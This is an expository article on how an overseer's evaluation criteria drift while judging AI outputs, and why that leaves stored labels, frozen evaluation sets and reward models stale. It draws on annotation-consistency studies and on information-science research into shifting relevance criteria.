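# Overseer goals that shift during specification and the staleness of fixed evaluation sets

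## Specifying a goal by judging examples

People who build AI systems often specify what they want by having someone judge samples of a system's work. That person records which answers are good, and developers use the records to train the system or test later versions of it. The method suits goals that nobody can write down in full, such as giving a helpful answer or writing a fair summary. It also depends on the person's idea of a good answer staying the same throughout. If that idea shifts partway through, the early records reflect the old one. *Staleness* is the gap between a stored judgment and the one the same person would give today.

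The *overseer* is the person or group whose judgments define what the system should do. An overseer can be one engineer, or a research team that pays other people to judge examples. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) hired labellers to compare summaries of Reddit posts and trained them to agree with the researchers' own judgments. The research team was the overseer, and the labellers judged on its behalf.

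### Why overseers judge instead of define

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it try things and giving it a numerical reward, so it needs a rule that produces the reward. In a video game, the rule can be the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The rule would have to work from the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to write one. A rough attempt often produces a robot that collects a high reward without doing what its owner wanted. The same problem arises with text, because no formula over words separates a good summary from a bad one.

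A person who can't fully define a clean table can still tell a clean one from a dirty one. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) describe the user as having only an implicit understanding of the objective. Their approach assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They grant that this assumption can fail, since checking a yes-or-no answer may take as much knowledge as producing it. Evaluation becomes easier again if the user also asks for an explanation, because explanations are usually easier to check than to write.

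An overseer could instead write a long document of instructions, and many do, but instructions leave some cases open. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that two engineers can read the same specification and come away with different ideas of how the system should handle an edge case. Judging an example of the edge case settles it according to what the overseer thought at the time.

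### The loop, step by step

Suppose an overseer wants a language model that summarises research papers. The model has summarised 100 papers, and the overseer will grade each summary as acceptable or not.

The overseer starts by choosing *criteria*, the properties to look for in an output, which here are accuracy and brevity. Anthropic's documentation for developers gives the usual advice, which is to define success criteria first and design the tests afterwards. Each criterion also needs a *threshold*, meaning how good an output must be before the overseer accepts it. For example, the overseer can't accept or reject an output for brevity until someone picks a limit, such as 150 words. Stiennon and colleagues asked how faithfully a summary conveyed the original post to a reader who would see only the summary, and they capped the length at 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They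 noted that even under the cap, the trade-off between a shorter summary and a fuller one involved an arbitrary decision.

Next the system in training, which researchers call the *policy*, produces outputs. In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns a probability to each possible next action based on everything that has happened so far. For a language model, the next action is the next token. The overseer reacts to the faults that appear in the batch of outputs, and a different policy would have produced different faults. Stiennon and colleagues drew summaries of each post from several sources, including the current policy, the initial policy and human-written summaries.

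The overseer then records judgments of the outputs, called *labels*. An *absolute label* judges one output on its own, as pass or fail or with a score from 1 to 5. A *comparative label* records which of two outputs is better. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), a study of a tool for refining criteria, calls these methods direct assessment and pairwise comparison. Comparisons can pick up small differences that a score misses, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of systems under test. Ten systems produce 45 pairs for every question.

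Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons from contractors, who read a task description of one or two sentences and then watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long. For each pair, the contractors chose the better clip, called the two equal, or declined to compare them. Each contractor went through several hundred to several thousand pairs, at about three to five seconds per pair.

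A comparative label does not show that the preferred answer is correct. As Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the answer only has to be better than the alternative shown. The label also does not record why the answer was preferred. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes it as reducing a judgment with many dimensions to a single comparison. If the overseer prefers one summary of a paper to another, the record will not show whether accuracy or brevity decided it. A plain "acceptable" also omits the reason for the verdict. An overseer who later changes the criteria therefore cannot tell from the records alone which verdicts would change, so someone has to read the outputs again.

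### What the labels become

A label on one summary is of little use by itself, since the next version of the model will write a different summary. Developers have to turn the labels into a method for judging new outputs.

One product is an *evaluation set*, a collection of tasks with a way of scoring the answers. Anthropic defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and allows the scoring to be done by code, a model or people. A *frozen* evaluation set keeps the tasks and the labels or scoring rules fixed while developers test one system after another on it. Developers freeze the set so that any change in the score should come from the system rather than the test.

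*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that turns a handful of grades into a scoring rule. A language model proposes criteria, which the user can edit, and then writes several candidate true-or-false checks for each one. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of outputs good or bad, and the tool favours checks that pass the good outputs and fail the bad ones. The user can then run the chosen checks on outputs that no one has read.

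A *reward model* is a model that developers train on past labels to predict how the overseer would judge a new output. The common form gives each output a score $r$ and relates the scores to choices through the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two outputs with equal scores each win half the time. An output with a one-point lead wins about 73% of comparisons, and one with a two-point lead wins about 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then alters the policy so that its outputs get higher scores from the reward model. The overseer sees few of these outputs. Christiano and colleagues intended this, because some systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for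 people to judge in full.

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria with scoring rules. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational measurement and ask that the criteria be explicit, organised, separable from one another and open to independent checking. Lambert prints one for a request from a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. It has ten items. "Exactly five distinct artifacts" is a hard rule; engaging language is a softer principle. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) sets out a simple way to turn such a list into a number. Each item $k$ gets a weight $w_k$ and a verdict $a_k$, which is 1 if the output meets the item and 0 if it does not, and the score is the weighted average:

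$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k a_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose the overseer of the paper summaries gives accuracy a weight of 2 and brevity a weight of 1. A short, accurate summary scores 1, and a long, accurate one scores two thirds. Developers can report the score as a test result or give it to the policy as a reward. Chen and colleagues document both uses.

A person or, increasingly, another language model still has to decide whether each item holds. Using a model this way is known as "LLM-as-a-judge", and Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) examined it systematically in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. The judge model receives the question and either one answer to score or two to compare, sometimes with a reference answer or a rubric. The paper warns that absolute scores are likely to change more than comparative ones when the judge model changes. Anthropic advises teams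 to calibrate such judges closely against human experts, and says occasional human review is enough after that. This is a sensible way to save experts' time, but it ties the judge to whatever standard the experts held when it was calibrated.

### The assumption of a fixed goal

These methods usually assume that the overseer has a single, unchanging goal and that each label is a sample of it with some noise, meaning random slips such as a misreading or a click on the wrong button. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) states this assumption explicitly. It treats a set of human preferences as a finite number of independent draws from one distribution, with a "true" set of preferences underneath and random errors on top. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes much the same, because it gives each output one underlying strength and treats every choice as a noisy sign of it. Christiano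 and colleagues allowed for further error by assuming that the human answers at random 10% of the time, so even a hopeless clip beats an excellent one in 5% of comparisons. Their model accounts for carelessness but doesn't allow for an overseer who has changed their mind.

It is convenient to assume that the overseer's goal stays fixed during labeling, because then a label from January is as useful as one from June, and averaging more labels gives a better estimate of that goal. Under this assumption, if the overseer gives the same output two different verdicts, one of them is a mistake. After each new batch, Stiennon and colleagues could retrain their reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, which is natural if every batch samples the same goal.

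The assumption that an overseer's judgments stay fixed is also sometimes close to true. Someone checking whether a list contains exactly five artifacts will reach the same answer next week, and Lambert considers the Bradley–Terry formula a useful approximation that often works well. Anthropic tries to design tasks so that the assumption holds, advising that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a good task. But agreement between experts at one moment does not guarantee that either would give the same verdict a month later. Lambert also notes that the Bradley–Terry model treats labels as independent, although a person's preferences can shift while labeling many examples in a row.

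After grading about 30 of the 100 summaries, the overseer notices that some hide uncertainty. For example, a paper reports a tentative effect in a small sample, and the summary presents the effect as established. The overseer had judged this summary accurate because the finding it reports is in the paper. The overseer now adds a third criterion, that a summary must state the uncertainty in the results, and grades the remaining 70 by all three, but leaves the first 30 labels unchanged.

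If the new criterion has a weight of 2, the score of a short, accurate summary that hides uncertainty drops from 1 to 3/5. With a threshold of 0.8, the same summary goes from accepted to rejected.

Suppose also that 20 of the 100 summaries have this fault and no other, and that 6 of the 20 were among the first 30. The records then contain 6 acceptances and 14 rejections for the same fault. A method that assumes a fixed goal will infer that the overseer dislikes hidden uncertainty but mislabels 30% of the summaries with this fault. That inference is wrong, and the error matters because random mistakes would tend to cancel, with some too lenient and some too harsh, while these six are all too lenient. They are explained by the date of the label, which the standard model does not include.

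So if the assumption is false, a frozen evaluation set measures how well a system meets a standard that the overseer may no longer hold, and a reward model learns a blend of standards that the overseer never held at any one time. It is harder still to decide whose judgment should count when the earlier and later overseer disagree. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) object that existing methods model human preferences with a single static reward function. In their example, Alice tells her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget all that and order fast food. Neither request is obviously a mistake. The summary case looks easier, since most people would side with the overseer who has noticed the hidden uncertainty, but a verdict can change for several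 reasons, and not all of them are improvements.

How much this matters in practice depends on how often people's criteria change while they judge examples. Shankar and colleagues named this *criteria drift* after watching people grade model outputs, though studies of how people search for information raised the issue much earlier. If criteria do change, it also matters how much this damages stored judgments, and whether the damage is the same for an evaluation set, a reward model and a rubric. The obvious remedy is *relabelling*, which means judging stored or new outputs under the current criteria. Relabelling the first 30 summaries would correct the six lenient labels, but it is less clear that it would reveal a fourth criterion that the overseer has learned to overlook by focusing on accuracy, brevity and uncertainty.

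## What can change when an overseer changes a verdict

Suppose the overseer of the paper summaries rereads one of the first 30, which had passed, and rejects it. The summary hasn't changed, but the overseer may have found something new to look for, become stricter, or misread the summary on one of the two occasions. What to do with the other 29 labels depends on which of these happened.

### A model of a single verdict

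The weighted rubric score can also describe a single verdict. Keep $w_k$ as the weight on criterion $k$, but let $f_k(x)$ be how well output $x$ does on it, on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of a plain yes or no. The overseer accepts the output if the weighted sum reaches a threshold $T$:

$$s(x) = \sum_k w_k f_k(x) \ge T$$

The weights add up to 1. Without that convention the model would be ambiguous, because halving every weight has the same effect on the verdicts as doubling the threshold.

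Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used a weighted sum of this kind to describe how people choose which of two patients should get a kidney. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) uses one to predict which of two chatbot answers a user will prefer. The model is a simplification because it lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another, whereas an overseer would probably reject a summary with an invented result however short it was. It can still distinguish seven things that can differ between two verdicts.

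| What changes | In the model | Example | Can it reverse a comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New criterion | A weight rises from zero | The overseer starts to look for stated uncertainty | Yes |
| Reinterpreted criterion | $f_k$ measures something else | "Accurate" meant that the paper contains each claim, and now means that the summary won't mislead a reader | Yes |
| Changed weights | Weights that were already positive shift | Brevity comes to matter less and accuracy more | Yes |
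| Moved threshold | $T$ rises or falls | The overseer has seen better summaries and expects more | No |
| Closer scrutiny | The overseer's estimate of $f_k(x)$ improves | The overseer starts checking figures against the paper | Yes, if one output has more hidden faults |
| Random inconsistency | Each reading adds a random error to $s(x)$ | The overseer skips a line | Yes, but in no lasting direction |
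| Different judge | Any of the above | A colleague takes over the grading | Yes |

A new or reinterpreted criterion counts as criteria drift if grading the outputs caused it. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses "rising standard" for both a higher threshold and closer scrutiny, since either makes the judge harder to satisfy. If closer scrutiny lowers every score by the same amount, nobody can tell it from a higher threshold by the verdicts alone. But closer scrutiny reveals faults that were there all along, which the overseer would probably have wanted to know about the first time.

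Reinterpretation is easy to miss because the wording of the rubric stays the same. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and another as actionable. They point out that consistency checks won't catch an annotator who applies an unintended reading every time. A change of judge is easier to spot if each label includes the judge's name. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) describes the "annotation drift" that occurs when team members leave and others replace them. It recommends a procedure for converting old labels to the new standard, because teams without one can lose a lot of data.

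Medical researchers make similar distinctions when studying quality-of-life questionnaires, under the name *response shift*. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, review Sprangers and Schwartz's three-part scheme. In *recalibration*, a patient who rated back pain at 5 out of 10 rates the same pain at 3 after experiencing the much worse pain of renal colic. In *reprioritization*, someone with a permanent injury comes to value relationships over physical functioning. In *reconceptualization*, someone who has had depression starts to count exhaustion as part of mental health. These correspond roughly to a moved threshold, changed weights and a new or reinterpreted criterion. They are hard to separate using scores alone. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* warns that reprioritization and non-uniform recalibration, in which the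 points on a question's answer scale shift by unequal amounts, may be mistaken for each other.

### Why comparisons survive a stricter overseer

An overseer who compares outputs A and B prefers the one with the higher score. The difference between the scores is

$$s(A) - s(B) = \sum_k w_k\,[f_k(A) - f_k(B)]$$

This formula includes the weights but not the threshold, so changing the weights can reverse which output is better. Raising the threshold can turn an acceptance into a rejection, but it can't change the order of the outputs.

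For example, let summary A score 0.9 for accuracy and 0.2 for stated uncertainty, and let summary B score 0.7 and 0.8.

| Weights (accuracy, uncertainty) | Threshold | Score of A | Score of B | Absolute labels | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Accept both | A |
| (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Accept A, reject B | A |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.74 | Accept both | B |

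With the original weights, raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 rejects B but doesn't change how the two summaries rank. With the new weights and the original threshold, the overseer still accepts both summaries but now prefers B. Someone who stored only the pass-or-fail labels would not notice this change. Comparative labels stay valid when the threshold moves, but here the new weights make them stale, so they are not always more durable than pass-or-fail labels.

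A small change in weights can reverse the comparison. If uncertainty has weight $w$ and accuracy has $1-w$, A leads by $0.2 - 0.8w$, so B overtakes it once $w$ passes 0.25. A reversal requires a trade-off between the criteria, because if A were at least as good as B on both, no choice of weights could put B ahead.

*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) addresses drift in a person's standard as they score an AI agent's behaviour in real time. It takes ten consecutive scores from a five-second window and converts them into comparisons with one another, assuming that the standard barely changes in five seconds. It ignores differences smaller than 5% of the scale. Comparing scores within a window removes the effect of a drifting threshold, but it would not remove the effect of drifting weights, because comparisons from early and late windows would then contradict each other.

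The result also applies to each pair of answers separately, so it may not hold for win rates, which combine many pairs. On Chatbot Arena, a public site, people compare answers from two anonymous models and can reject both. Suppose the stronger model wins on 40 of 50 easy prompts and 25 of 50 hard ones, or 65% overall. If voters become stricter and reject both answers to every hard prompt, its share of the remaining votes rises to 80%, although nobody has changed their mind about which answer is better. Chen, Zheng and Zhu acknowledge this gap in the theory. On Arena in 2024, however, the stronger model's share stayed flat while voters rejected both answers increasingly often.

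### Concept drift

Machine-learning researchers already have a term for data that go out of date, which is *concept drift*. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) defines it as a change over time in the joint probability of inputs $X$ and labels $y$, which splits into two parts:

$$P(X, y) = P(X)\,P(y \mid X)$$

In a system that detects card fraud, $P(X)$ changes if customers start shopping at night, and $P(y \mid X)$ changes if night-time purchases, which used to be innocent, are now mostly fraudulent. In both cases the world has changed, but whether a purchase was fraudulent is still a fact that someone can check. Retraining on recent data makes sense because those data describe the conditions the system now faces.

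When an overseer reverses a verdict on a stored summary, the summary and the paper haven't changed. The formula for concept drift alone doesn't exclude this case, since the probability of the label "acceptable" has changed for a given input. *Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes* (2025) uses a reader's changing interest in news articles as an example of concept drift. But this case differs from fraud detection, where old labels were right about old purchases and new labels are right about new ones. Two opposite verdicts on the same summary contradict each other, and the later one isn't right just because it is later. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, named this *concept evolution*, a change in the labeller's own idea of a category such as spam.

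A change in $P(X)$ can also look like a change in the overseer. If a new version of the model writes vaguer summaries, the overseer will accept fewer of them under the same standard. A falling acceptance rate on new outputs is therefore poor evidence that the overseer has become stricter. To test whether the standard has changed, the overseer has to judge some old outputs again.

### The noise floor

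People contradict their own verdicts even when their goals stay the same. How often they do so is called the *noise floor*. Reversals are evidence of a changed goal only if they occur more often than this or follow a different pattern.

*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) measured how often annotators contradicted themselves on four language tasks. The annotators decided whether a text was offensive, whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective, whether one sentence followed from or contradicted another, and whether an expression referred to anything. Crowdworkers in the United States labeled 50 items per task, then labeled the same items again after two weeks. Of the 30 people who began, 16 finished both rounds of all four tasks, and they repeated their own label 74.2% of the time. Self-agreement ranged from 69.2% on sentiment to 80.5% on reference,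 and the most consistent annotator reached only 81.5%.

Two different annotators agreed with each other 66.7% of the time, only 7.5 percentage points less often than the same annotator gave the same answer when asked twice.

The 25% figure comes from items the researchers chose because earlier annotators had disagreed on them, so it is not a general rate of human error. The researchers also accept that some of the inconsistency may come from inattention. They hoped that comparing self-agreement with agreement between people would separate ambiguous items from subjective ones, but their experiment did not support this. For most datasets, nobody knows how often annotators contradict themselves. The team searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported self-agreement.

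A little carelessness can produce a 25% disagreement rate. Suppose an annotator has a fixed view on a yes-or-no question but gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, independently each time. Two answers will differ with probability $2e(1-e)$, which is 25.5% when $e$ is 15%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if one output has a one-point lead, two comparisons of the same pair will disagree 39% of the time ($2 \times 0.73 \times 0.27$) even if the scores don't change.

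People also judge real comparisons inconsistently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and favoured the same answer 68% of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called one answer much better (73.9%) than when they had called it slightly better (58.6%). Keswani and colleagues found that people changed their choice of which patient should get a kidney 6–20% of the time, and were least consistent when each patient had some advantages over the other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators gave identical responses the top similarity score in 46 of 48 cases, but repeated their exact overall rating for ordinary pairs in only 16 of 24. An overseer therefore has to use borderline summaries to measure the noise floor for them.

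Noise doesn't always average out. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. If less consistent annotators came to make up more of the pool, the labels would become more lenient, as if someone had moved the threshold.

### Evidence of a changed goal

A single reversed verdict is weak evidence that the overseer's goal has changed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the goal has changed in a way that is sure to flip the verdict on a particular summary, and that an overseer with an unchanged goal would flip it 25% of the time anyway. If the verdict flips, the chance that the goal has changed is $0.10/(0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.25)$, or about 31%, so noise is still the more likely explanation.

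The direction of many reversals is more informative. If an overseer with a fixed goal accepts a summary with probability $p$ on each reading, then accepting it and later rejecting it has probability $p(1-p)$, and so does the opposite order, so reversals in the two directions should roughly balance. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, checked for this balance with 80 hidden repeats per annotator. One annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, and the other changed two to "annoying" and none away. A McNemar test, which measures whether the imbalance is larger than chance would produce, found no drift in either annotator. If the overseer of the paper summaries regrades the first 30 and reverses six verdicts, all from acceptance to rejection, the chance of so one-sided a result from noise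 is about 3%. This only works if the overseer also regrades the rejected summaries, because rechecking only the acceptances can reveal reversals in only one direction.

A changed goal can still produce balanced reversals, because new weights can raise some outputs and lower others. Keswani and colleagues therefore collected 60 choices per session, fitted a separate set of weights to each session, and checked how far the fitted models agreed. Some participants gave unstable answers to repeated questions while their fitted models stayed fairly stable, which suggests noise around a steady goal. Others dropped factors over time and relied more on the one they considered most important. They may have been forming a considered view or getting tired, and the researchers concluded that choices alone could not show which.

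When an overseer adds a new criterion, no set of weights on the old criteria can explain the verdicts. If two summaries are equally accurate and equally short, and the overseer prefers the same one every time, something else must matter. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) applies this test in a robot that estimates how well its known features explain a person's input and looks for a new feature when the fit is poor. An erratic person would also produce a poor fit, so the test works best alongside repeated judgments.

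A changed goal should also persist. If an overseer judges a summary four times and accepts it twice, noise makes all six possible orders equally likely, so two acceptances followed by two rejections will occur one time in six. Noise is a much less likely explanation when many summaries switch at about the same date, but the switches could still reflect a loss of attention. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes an annotator who labelled 200 images, was nearly perfect for about the first 120, then deteriorated sharply, and passed only six of ten attention checks. A rest would probably reverse that kind of decline but should not reverse a change of goal.

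*Control items* are unchanged outputs that the overseer judges repeatedly, ideally mixed in with new ones. They rule out a change in the outputs' quality as the reason for a changed verdict. They work best close to the pass threshold, since an excellent summary will pass before and after most changes. One item is rarely enough to show that one person's judgment has changed. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had scientists rate the same research idea twice, and calculated that an individual's rating had to move about 4.4 points out of 10 before they could be confident the change was real.

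People are unreliable at explaining what changed when they revise a verdict. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 participants chose the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. A reason is better evidence if the overseer gives it before regrading and it predicts which verdicts will change. For example, an overseer who says that summaries must state uncertainty should then reverse the verdicts on summaries that hide it, and reverse the others no more often than the noise floor.

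### Was the criterion discovered or created?

Suppose that in one session the overseer starts requiring summaries to state uncertainty and, after reading "This paper" as an opening forty times, also starts requiring them not to open that way. Each new criterion produces lasting reversals in one direction, and the overseer can explain both criteria.

The rule about uncertainty looks like a discovery, because the overseer presumably always wanted readers to understand the paper correctly, and would have rejected even the first summary if someone had pointed out what it left out. The rule about openings looks like a product of the batch. A reader who sees only one summary won't mind how it begins, and an overseer who had graded more varied summaries would never have thought of the rule. One test is to have the overseer, or a similar person, grade a different batch and see whether the criterion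 comes up again. Asking about the fault at the outset is quicker, but may lead the overseer to adopt a criterion they didn't already have.

Sometimes there may be no answer to what changed, because the overseer had no settled preference to begin with. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of psychology research, including work by Paul Slovic, which found that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. One annotator in their data scored a chatbot's neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer can be read as balanced or evasive, and the annotator may have had no settled view about which mattered more. Likewise, the overseer may not have given uncertainty any weight, even zero, until the question came up.

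They do not think all preferences are like this, and they list signs of a genuine one, such as stability over time and under rewording. But a created criterion can develop those signs later. Wu cites experiments in which people whose choices had been secretly swapped later made new choices consistent with the swap. Stability after the change therefore can't show that the criterion existed before it.

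If the overseer discovered the criterion, the six lenient labels were mistakes even by the overseer's own standard at the time, and correcting them should be uncontroversial. If grading created the criterion, the labels accurately recorded what the overseer wanted at the time, and replacing them means putting the overseer's later preferences ahead of the earlier ones.

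## How relevance criteria change during information search

Researchers who study libraries and search engines encountered the problem of changing criteria decades before people began grading chatbot answers. In their studies, searchers look through documents and judge which ones are relevant. A searcher starts with a rough idea of what they need and learns more from each document, much as the overseer learns from each summary.

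### One query, one set of results

*The design of browsing and berrypicking techniques for the online search interface* (Bates, 1989) describes a simple "classic model" of searching that information science had used for more than 25 years. A person writes a query to express an information need. The system compares the query with a short description of each document, such as its subject terms, and returns one set of results. Researchers can then measure precision, the share of the results that are relevant, and recall, the share of all the relevant documents that the system found. Both measures need a fixed judgment of which documents are relevant.

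In the 1960s Gerard Salton added feedback to this picture. The user marked which of the first results were useful, the system adjusted the query to match, and the cycle repeated until precision and recall were as high as possible. Bates pointed out that Salton's experiments still assumed that the need behind the query stayed the same whatever the user read along the way. For the user to change the query after seeing some documents would have been "unfair", in her word, because it would have broken the design of the experiment. The feedback only helped the system describe a fixed need more accurately, and a standard reward model uses each new batch of labels in the same way.

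Bates argued that in real searches, each new piece of information can often change what the person is looking for. She called this an *evolving search*. Suppose a student wants papers on how nurses use medical databases, and one of the first results argues that nurses mostly ask their colleagues. The student may drop the databases and start looking for papers on advice between colleagues. The question itself has changed, not just its wording, so a paper that answered the first question perfectly may now be useless. Bates also observed that people collect useful references one at a time, which she compared to picking berries. She treated this as separate from evolving search, since people can collect references this way even when their need stays the same.

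She ran no experiment of her own and relied on earlier studies and reviews, mostly of academics in the social sciences and humanities. She claimed that the classic model describes some searches, but perhaps not most. A query can also change while the criteria for judging documents stay the same. The student who moved on from databases may still want papers that are recent, readable and by someone reputable. To find out whether those standards change too, researchers have to record the reasons people give for accepting and rejecting documents.

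### Eleven students and a thesis proposal

Vakkari and Hakala (2000), in *Changes in relevance criteria and problem stages in task performance*, followed eleven students through a one-term course in which each wrote a research proposal for a master's thesis. The students searched a database at the beginning, middle and end of the course. They thought aloud as they searched, gave interviews before and after, and kept research and search diaries. The system also logged what they did. An earlier report in Finnish, Hakala and Vakkari (1999), *Relevanssikriteerien muutokset ja ongelman jäsentyminen tehtäväprosessissa*, gives many of the numbers.

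After each search, the students marked what in each reference made them want or not want the full document. They rated each reference irrelevant, partly relevant or highly relevant. At the second and third meetings, they also judged the documents they had obtained since the last search. The researchers sorted the reasons into 26 categories, such as topic, recency, author and length.

The clearest change concerned general information. The students wanted it at the start, when they were still finding their way around a subject, and mostly turned it down by the end. The percentages in the Finnish report work out as follows:

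| Search | Times "general" counted in favour | Times "general" counted against |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 19 | 5 |
| Middle | 24 | 15 |
| End | 6 | 14 |

The same property went from a reason for accepting a document to a reason for rejecting it. Being on topic remained the most common criterion for references, with over 40% of mentions in every round. Hakala and Vakkari concluded that the students meant different things by "on topic" at different times, first a general treatment of the subject and later a specific one. A count of mentions would not have shown this reinterpretation.

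The study's best-known finding is that criteria for full documents changed more than criteria for references. For references, no group of criteria gained or lost more than about ten percentage points over the term. For documents, reasons related to content rose from 29% to 49% of mentions. The researchers plausibly explain that people usually revise their picture of a task after reading a whole document, and that a reference gives them much less to go on. But the students gave only 63 reasons for the 15 documents they had obtained by the second meeting, and 35 for the 11 more they had obtained by the third. Mentions of content went from 18 to 17, so their share rose because the students gave fewer reasons of other kinds. Shares based on so few mentions also vary more than shares based on the 350 to 430 reasons the students gave for references in each round, so some of the difference between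 documents and references may be chance.

Vakkari and Hakala also found that students with a more structured task were better at telling relevant sources from others. The evidence in the Finnish report is mainly how the students sorted their references. They rejected 61% in the first round and 73% in the second, as the theory predicts, but only 63% in the third. The researchers attribute the drop to a change of purpose, because by then almost all the students were thinking about the whole thesis rather than the proposal. The rise to 73% could also mean that the students had become stricter or that their second search turned up worse results. If they had become better at sorting, they might have put fewer references in the middle category, but its share was 16% in both the first and second rounds.

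The students judged new references in each round, so the study had no control items, but it did record what happened to references they had already accepted. Of the 86 they rated partly or highly relevant in the first round, they had obtained 15 by the second meeting, still meant to obtain 11, and had decided against the other 60. They later dropped 30 of the 53 they accepted in the second round. They therefore changed their verdicts far more often than the rate of about 25% that inconsistency alone produced in the annotation study by Abercrombie and colleagues. But every participant had trouble getting hold of documents, and a student who gives up on a document that the library can't supply has not changed criteria. The direction of the reversals isn't evidence of changed criteria either, because nobody asked the students to look again at the references they had rejected.

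The researchers were cautious about these findings. In the English version, they write that the findings support their hypothesis "to a certain extent". In the Finnish version, they call the results indicative and add that a clearer understanding of the task did not greatly change the students' views of relevant information.

### Larger samples and weaker effects

Arthur Taylor tried to gather stronger statistical evidence on the question. His doctoral dissertation, *Relevance Criterion Choices in Relation to Search Progress* (2009), reports three studies of undergraduates at an American university, with 39, 82 and 53 participants. Taylor, Zhang and Amadio published the study of 39 as a journal article, *Examination of relevance criteria choices and the information search process* (2009).

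In that study, the students had an hour or two to find at least ten documents for an exam question comparing fixed and flexible exchange rates. They then filled in a form for each document, rating its relevance from 1 to 10, naming the stage of the search they had been in, such as "learning about the topic" or "extracting useful information", and picking the criteria they had used from a list of eleven. The other two studies followed students for four to five weeks through a course project on computing topics. These students used a modified search engine that prompted them for the same kinds of information as they searched.

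Taylor tested for a link between stage and criteria with the chi-square statistic, which compares each observed count $O$ with the count $E$ that would be expected if there were no link:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O - E)^2}{E}$$

A large value means that chance is an unlikely explanation. With two counts to compare, the usual cut-off is 3.84.

In the first study, Taylor found no significant link between search stage and choice of criteria across all the stages, whether the documents were highly, partly or barely relevant. Only comparisons between selected pairs of stages gave significant results. For example, students chose recency 16 times while "focusing" and 33 times while "browsing". But they made more choices of every kind while browsing, and recency's share of the total rose only from 10.5% to 14.5%.

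The same problem affects the study of 82 students, in which Taylor compared three early stages, combined, with the later "extracting" stage. Students chose accuracy as a criterion 105 times in the early stages and 152 times while extracting, which gives a chi-square of 8.6 if equal counts are expected. But they made more choices overall while extracting (1,376, compared with 969 earlier), and accuracy made up about 11% of the choices both times. With expected counts in proportion to those totals, chi-square falls to 0.02. Taylor reported that nine criteria became more important in the later stage, but the same correction puts all nine below the significance cut-off. The test also treats every choice as independent, although each student made dozens of them.

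Shares are a better guide to how much the criteria changed. The table gives each criterion's share of the choices for relevant documents in the first and last stages of the two longer studies. The figures for the 53 students include only criteria they rated at least somewhat important.

| Criterion | 82 students | 53 students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10.3% → 11.2% | 10.0% → 7.0% |
| Recency | 8.1% → 6.3% | 7.9% → 10.8% |
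| Novelty | 1.4% → 3.4% | 7.9% → 5.9% |
| Breadth | 6.2% → 3.9% | 4.3% → 2.2% |
| Depth | 9.2% → 8.7% | 4.3% → 10.2% |

Most of the changes are two or three percentage points, and only breadth moved in the same direction in both groups. The largest change, in depth among the 53 students, is a difference between 6 choices and 19. In that study the overall test narrowly missed significance, and the criterion students marked as most important for each document did not shift significantly. Taylor acknowledged that some of the variation arose because students reported the extracting stage more often than the others.

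It is also unclear how well the students could identify their stage. In the first study, they assigned 43% of the documents to more than one stage. In the longer studies, some reported being at the very start of their search while preparing the final presentation. Taylor took this to mean that people go through the stages repeatedly, which seems likely. If they do, comparing "early" and "late" stages is not the same as comparing early and late dates.

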